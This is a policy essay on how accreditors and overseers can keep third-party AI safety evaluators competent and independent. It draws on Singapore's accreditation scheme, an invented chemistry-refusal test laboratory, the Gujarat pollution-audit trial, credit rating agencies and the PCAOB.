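The foundation says accreditation covers a documented scope at the time of assessment and does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said accreditation recognises specific competencies and does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system. AsiaOne's report of the launch does not list each firm's competencies, so a buyer should ask a firm for its accredited scope before hiring it.

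Accreditation lasts only 12 months, so the foundation can update its requirements at each renewal. The short term suits AI testing, because firms that showed they could test chatbots may need different skills to trace an agent's actions through a long task. On launch day IMDA also published a starter kit for testing AI agents, which Ng called a "living document" (CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* reported).

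The five criteria do not include independence from clients. The foundation charges no fees, which helps small firms, but it also introduces accredited firms to potential customers. An accreditor that promotes the firms it approves has a reason to want many of them. The foundation is not Singapore's national accreditation body, so foreign buyers should not assume that the international recognition arrangement covers the five testers. The national body is the Singapore Accreditation Council, which separately accredits certifiers of AI management systems.

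Alex Leung, a co-founder of Vulcan, told The Straits Times that many testers just run public benchmarks or generic attack prompts against a client's system. He argued that proper testing has to fit the application, its tools, its data and the threats it faces. He is probably right that tailored tests are better at finding faults, though his firm sells them. But if two firms each design their own tests for the same client, their results can't be compared, so an accreditor has to judge how each firm designs its tests rather than compare their results.

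### An invented laboratory applies

In this invented example, a laboratory with 12 staff, two of them chemists, applies for ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for a single test of whether a model refuses dangerous chemistry requests. The laboratory sends the model 400 requests, five times each, and a second AI model marks each of the 2,000 replies as a refusal or an answer.

The laboratory's first draft of its scope reads:

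> Safety testing of generative AI systems, including chemical and other catastrophic risks.

This is far too broad. The laboratory has one test, on one subject, and "safety" is not something it measures. A customer could take the wording to cover biological weapons, AI agents or an expert's attempts to get round the model's safeguards. After a discussion with the accreditor, the laboratory proposes this:

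> The scope covers measuring the percentage of requests in set R, edition 2, that a fixed version of a text-only AI model refuses, using procedure P7, edition 3. The set contains 400 written requests in English for help with making toxic chemicals. The laboratory sends each request five times, each time as a single message. The scope excludes other languages, images, models connected to tools, attempts to bypass safeguards, and any opinion on whether the model is safe.

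Under a flexible scope, the laboratory could replace individual requests, but this wording would still stop it from selling an accredited test of a chatbot in Mandarin.

The assessors read the documents, visit the office and watch a test. The laboratory runs the test on a freely downloadable model because its only client will not let them see its model. The assessors report three findings.

1. *The grader misses answers that look like refusals.* The laboratory had compared the grading model with a chemist on 200 replies and found 97% agreement. But only 12 of those replies gave real help, and the grading model marked six of them as refusals because they began with an apology. The laboratory would have reported that the model answered 3% of requests when the true figure was 6%. Twelve replies are too few to measure the problem, since the real share of missed answers could be anywhere from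 about 21% to 79%. The laboratory has to collect about 100 replies that give help, which would narrow the margin to around 10 points either way, and then improve the grader.
2. *The records do not identify the model.* One report gives only the product's name. The developer could have changed the filters halfway through the three-day test. The laboratory must record the exact version, get the developer's written confirmation that nothing changed, and repeat some requests at the end to check.
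3. *One chemist does too much.* The same person wrote the requests and settled every borderline grade, while the other chemist was on leave. The laboratory must arrange for a second qualified person to grade a sample without seeing the first person's marks.

The laboratory corrects all three within four months. It now has a documented and repeatable method, but no other laboratory has run the test. The accreditor could wait, which might leave the laboratory without the income to continue, or grant a full accreditation, which would overstate the evidence. A provisional approval is a better option:

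> This provisional accreditation is valid from 1 March 2027 to 31 August 2028, for the scope above only. We examined the laboratory's staff, records and procedure, and watched it test one openly available model. No other laboratory has reproduced its results. The accreditation will end on 31 August 2028 unless the laboratory has by then taken part in a comparison with another laboratory and let us watch a test of a client's model. The laboratory must tell us before it changes its grading model. Every report must carry the words "provisional accreditation", and no report may state that a model is safe or that it meets a legal requirement.

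If no second laboratory exists by 2028, the accreditor could supply a test item with a known answer and rewrite the condition, but it should not let the approval renew automatically.

Britain tried something similar with digital identity checks in 2022. Certifiers could issue their first certificates while their accreditation was still under way, but UKAS expected them to already hold its accreditation for information security, according to TheBigRedGuide. The invented laboratory has no earlier accreditation, which is a reason to keep its scope so narrow.

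### Signs that a first round is failing

An accreditor that never refuses an applicant or grants a narrower scope than requested may not be checking much, but a handful of approvals is weak evidence of this. If one applicant in five were unfit, an accreditor would still have a 33% chance of seeing no unfit applicants among its first five (0.8^5), but only about a 1% chance among its first 20. Weak applicants also tend to withdraw quietly. UKAS reported eight applications in 2024 and named seven certifiers a year later. The eighth could have withdrawn, fallen behind or failed. Accreditors should therefore publish the number of applications, withdrawals, failures and narrowed scopes.

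A scope can also cover more than the evidence supports. Anyone with access to the file can check this by comparing each line of the scope with the tests the assessors witnessed. The summary of NQA's accredited work covers AI management systems in a single line. That would be a warning sign for a testing laboratory, but it is normal for certifiers, who all audit against the same standard. Still, a buyer can't tell from that line whether UKAS watched NQA audit a company that builds large models or one that only uses a chatbot.

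It is a problem if an evaluator presents certificates as accredited when it issued them before the accreditor had witnessed any of its work. BSI has handled a similar situation properly. It offers a pilot assessment of biometric systems under the EU's AI Act while it seeks designation as a notified body, but the service only helps companies prepare until BSI is designated, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. An evaluator that later gains accreditation should not simply reissue its old certificates with the new mark, because the accreditor never examined that work.

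Assessors should also expect to find some problems in the first round. Even experienced certifiers had to adapt to requirements that ISO published only in July 2025, and AI laboratories have more ways to make mistakes. If a round produces no findings, the assessors may lack the expertise to spot problems, and the accreditor could ask an outside expert to repeat one assessment.

Some failures will show only at renewal. The first five Singapore accreditations expire in October 2027. By then, the guidance on testing agents will probably have changed. If the foundation renews all five without watching the firms test anything new, the 12-month limit will have made no difference.

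## Keeping approved evaluators independent and accountable

An evaluator can earn its approval honestly and become less reliable afterwards. In most AI evaluations, the company under assessment chooses the evaluator, controls what it can see, often pays it and decides whether to invite it back. Brundage and colleagues warned that evaluators may avoid findings that could lose them future access, even if the developer doesn't ask them to.

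Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator. METR takes no money for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it relies on for its research and engineering, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic now sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. METR is the only one in the top tier, with access close to an employee's. There is no sign that Anthropic uses promotion as a reward, but an evaluator in the lowest tier can't rule out that its findings will affect its chances of moving up.

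OpenAI signed up four assessors in November 2026. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to.

### Credit ratings and breast implants

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the US Securities and Exchange Commission officially recognized the large credit rating agencies, and many financial rules relied on their ratings. A bank selling a mortgage-backed bond chose the agency and paid the fee, so it could shop for the rating it wanted. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating.

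The agencies underestimated how far house prices could fall, which explains part of this, but there is also evidence that fees mattered. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of companies that had ratings from two agencies, one that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

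The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had approved PIP's quality system, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined the implants or PIP's business records. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

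This could have happened even if TÜV Rheinland did not favour its client. An evaluator can miss a fraud for a decade if it looks only at what the client shows it, on dates the client knows. The EU medical device regulation now requires an unannounced visit at least once every five years. An AI evaluator could similarly test the public chatbot through ordinary customer accounts and compare the results with those from the version the developer supplied.

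### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence on keeping evaluators honest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly report from an environmental auditor they hired and paid. Audit teams needed set qualifications and fresh certification every two years. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports.

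Factories reported paying about $480 for an audit, well below the cost of three visits and a set of laboratory tests. Some auditors evidently never took the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with all 473 factories subject to the rule in two regions. About half stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

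- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for suspended particles, while repeat checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly one reading in 20. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors.

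The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above it. Honest reports therefore changed factories' behaviour mainly where a bad report had serious consequences.

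The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Some evidence suggests that checks and accuracy pay both helped. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, and audit firms that had recently had a repeat check became more accurate, even at factories under the old system. The changes also depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and still skip the work. If factories choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency still win business despite the checks. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the tests can't afford to do them, however it was chosen.

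The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was such a poor baseline that the result was predictable. That is fair, and the gains in AI evaluation would probably be smaller, since nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results. But the old system already had the usual parts of an approval scheme, including qualification rules, renewal, rotation and the threat of losing certification, and auditors still filed false reports on a large scale.

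### Assigning evaluators and pooling the money

The closest AI proposal to the Gujarat reform is *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation. It recommends that the US government set up a clearinghouse to oversee AI auditing firms, accredit them against minimum standards, fund them through an industry fee and assign them to audits. One reason for a separate body is that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

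The trial supports assigning auditors and paying them centrally, but only alongside repeat checks. The memo's four recommendations don't mention repeat checks, though government oversight of auditing firms could include them. Assignment can make reports more honest, but it doesn't ensure that anyone submits to an audit. The fee would be opt-in, so a developer that disliked its assigned evaluator might leave. Gujarat's factories couldn't opt out, yet about 30% of them filed no audit in a typical year, with or without the reform.

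Access is harder still, because an AI evaluator can't take a sample from an outlet pipe as a pollution auditor can. Without a legal right of access, even a completely independent assigned evaluator could learn very little.

Random assignment also works best when evaluators are interchangeable. SecureBio tests biological risks, while Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, studies what happens inside models. A clearinghouse would have to choose randomly among evaluators with the same specialty, and some specialties may have only one or two.

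Pooled funding could start while developers still choose their own evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund run by an independent non-profit, with minimum criteria for assessors and a list of approved methods that can change over time. Having a non-profit run the fund would ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment, Jefferson Public Radio reported. But in Gujarat the pool paid auditors whom the factories had not chosen. If developers still choose, an evaluator that wants more work has to please them, even though the pool pays.

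The fee also has to cover the cost of a proper audit. Brundage and colleagues priced a basic frontier audit at $300,000 or more, so a pool that offered $100,000 would repeat the mistake of Gujarat's old market. The paper also considers payment by insurers, who want accurate estimates of risk because they pay for losses, but it recommends no single payment model because there is so little evidence.

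Donations raise similar questions. Transluce, another of OpenAI's assessors, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as personal donations without conditions. It had received nothing from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Gifts from individuals are different from client fees, and some donors want their employer to face tougher scrutiny. Miles Brundage, the lead author of the auditing paper, raised $7.5 million for an institute that promotes such audits, partly from AI company employees who "know where the bodies are buried", The Decoder reported. But many donors' wealth depends on the value of the company their money helps to evaluate.

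Transluce bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, but a staff rule can't remove dependence on donors. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many evaluators belong to one network of shared funders, board members and former colleagues. If so, replacing one evaluator with another may provide less independence than it appears to.

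### Rotation and waiting periods

Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same factory wasn't enough to keep auditors independent, because a factory that had to change auditors could pick another lenient one. Rotation works better if someone other than the factory chooses the replacement.

Frequent rotation also has a drawback, because each new evaluator has to learn how a developer trains its models, stores its logs and makes decisions. Duflo and colleagues suggested assignments of more than a year where auditors face this kind of start-up work. A sensible rule for frontier developers might be a three-year term that the developer can neither shorten nor renew.

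Waiting periods address conflicts of interest from an evaluator's past or future jobs, which the Gujarat trial didn't test. Random assignment and a flat fee do nothing about an evaluator who hopes to work for the client next year or who worked there last month. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who left OpenAI, joined METR and is credited on a report that assessed OpenAI, among other companies. The AEF-1 checklist attached to the report doesn't mention the earlier job.

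Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods both for client staff who join an evaluator, whom California's AB 1405 already restricts, and for evaluator staff who join a client. They accept that long waiting periods could exclude too many experts from a small field, so they suggest letting recent client employees work on narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor with no such ties. That seems workable if the audit report names those people and their tasks. After an audit, the leaders who decide what the report concludes most need a waiting period. An evaluator could ban them from joining the client for a year and pay them for part of that time, because otherwise few people would accept the job.

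### Letting other evaluators check the work

Caroline Siegel Singh, a co-author of the clearinghouse memo, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge their quality. In Gujarat, publication alone might have raised suspicions. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, which readers with enough reports could have noticed. But factories might have been cleaning up only as much as the law required. Ruling that out took a second measurement, which found only 19% of readings in that range.

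Readers of AI audits could look for similar clusters, such as scores just under developers' own release limits. This would work for recruitment software, where there could be thousands of audits, but not for the few frontier developers. Checking their audits requires a second evaluator with access to the same model.

Publication terms are improving, though unevenly. METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. It can also explain what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it considers the removal justified. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research, one of its assessors, to redact confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings, according to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can't publish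 what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Disclosing this is useful to readers, but OpenAI still decides whether the conversation itself can be published as evidence.

### An overseer of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would set standards for AI auditors, inspect their work and withdraw their credentials. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI version would be a non-profit, so that it could pay more than a government agency, but a government would approve its standards. To prevent capture by industry or by one government, it would have many outsiders on its board, and several governments would appoint members.

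In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits inspected, up from 34% in 2021. The rate fell to 39% in 2024. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a weak audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. But these auditors were licensed professionals working to detailed standards, nearly two decades after inspections began. If an AI overseer inspected 50 audits and found nothing wrong, it would probably have missed problems.

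The record is weaker evidence that inspections improve audits, because nobody knows what the rate would have been without inspections. The PCAOB also leaves the basic conflict of interest in place, since companies still choose and pay their auditors. In Gujarat, repeat checks came with changes to how auditors were chosen and paid. An overseer for AI evaluators would probably do more good alongside a system that assigns evaluators to developers than as a substitute for one.

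Brundage and colleagues suggest that a second auditor with equal access could redo some audits. A full repeat would be expensive, and it would expose the developer's secrets to another team. An inspector could instead check much of the work from the first evaluator's files, by regrading a sample of transcripts and reviewing the records as an accreditor's assessor would. That would catch careless or dishonest work, but only testing the model again could reveal a successful attack that the first evaluator never tried.

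### How many reports to check

A simple sum shows how much checking is needed to deter leniency. The figures are invented. Suppose a lenient report gains an evaluator $50,000, perhaps because a grateful client hires it again, and losing its approval would cost it $400,000 in future income. If *p* is the chance that a lenient report leads to the loss of approval, leniency pays on average whenever

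50,000 > *p* × 400,000

which means whenever *p* is below 1/8. Repeat checks therefore have to catch more than one lenient report in eight, and the approving body has to act every time. In reality, checks miss things and authorities hesitate.

| Reports rechecked | Chance that a check detects leniency | Chance that the authority then withdraws approval | Expected loss per lenient report | Does leniency pay? |
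|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | $80,000 | No |
| 20% | 70% | 100% | $56,000 | No |
| 20% | 70% | 50% | $28,000 | Yes |
| 40% | 70% | 50% | $56,000 | No |

Checking 20% of reports, as in Gujarat, is enough if the authority always acts on what it finds, but not if it acts only half the time. Acting more consistently can help as much as doubling the checks.

Checks also have to catch more lenient reports when a client is worth more. If one large developer provides most of an evaluator's work and a lenient report protects $300,000 of it, checks have to catch three in four. The calculation changes again when an evaluator writes many lenient reports. An evaluator that writes ten in a year gains $500,000 but can lose its approval only once, so if approval is still worth $400,000, no amount of checking makes honesty more profitable. A fine for each lenient report, or repayment of the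 fee, would fix this.

Checks can also punish honest evaluators, because two competent laboratories may get different results from the same chatbot. One disagreement is therefore weak grounds for withdrawing approval, and the direction of errors over many reports is better evidence. If honest errors are equally likely to go either way, ten out of ten would favour the client by chance only once in 1,024 cases. Gujarat's researchers similarly averaged each auditor's errors over many readings before setting its pay.

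### Suspending an evaluator

Under Gujarat's rules, an auditor found to have filed false reports could lose its certification, and the authority could void its reports for other factories. Such penalties are hard to use because they also hurt innocent clients. An AI authority would face the same problem if suspending one evaluator left several developers without a valid audit, or left nobody approved to test for biological risks. Even where revocation is mandatory, as under the FRONTIER Act, an official who fears the consequences can avoid making the finding that triggers revocation.

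A partial suspension is easier to impose than a full one. The authority could first stop the evaluator from accepting new work in the affected part of its scope, then have someone recheck a sample of its earlier reports. Reports that pass could remain valid, and the public register could mark the others as doubtful. The authority should also publish the reason for the suspension and the conditions for lifting it. A developer whose audit lapses through no fault of its own would need a fixed period to get a new one, with extra monitoring if its model is high-risk.

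### Liability and protection for bad news

Lawsuits from victims can also hold evaluators accountable, but their outcomes are unpredictable. In the implant case, the EU court ruled that national law determines whether patients could claim damages from the notified body. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland in 2017, but the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in 2021.

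Full liability could drive evaluators away from the most dangerous frontier AI models. Suppose an evaluator charges $500,000 for an audit and faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 billion judgment. The expected cost is $1 million, twice the fee. A small non-profit would go bankrupt long before it paid the full judgment, so victims would get little. Brundage and colleagues therefore support limited legal protection for auditors who follow established best practice, as long as victims still have someone to sue. The FRONTIER Act's protection goes further, covering everything short of wilful misconduct. Capping damages for negligence, for example at ten times the fee, would protect evaluators from ruin and still give them a reason to be careful.

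An evaluator also needs protection from the company it criticises. Brundage and colleagues describe the risk that a developer sues over an honest report that hurt its sales or share price, or suspends the accounts of researchers who test its models without permission. A law could block lawsuits over findings that an evaluator reached in good faith by a disclosed method. It is harder to stop a developer from quietly declining to renew access, because its motive is difficult to prove. Fixed terms help because the developer can't threaten to end access early.

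Evaluators depend on the developer's employees as well. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An evaluation contract could list subjects that staff may discuss with evaluators without asking a manager, and give staff a confidential way to report anything else to the overseer.
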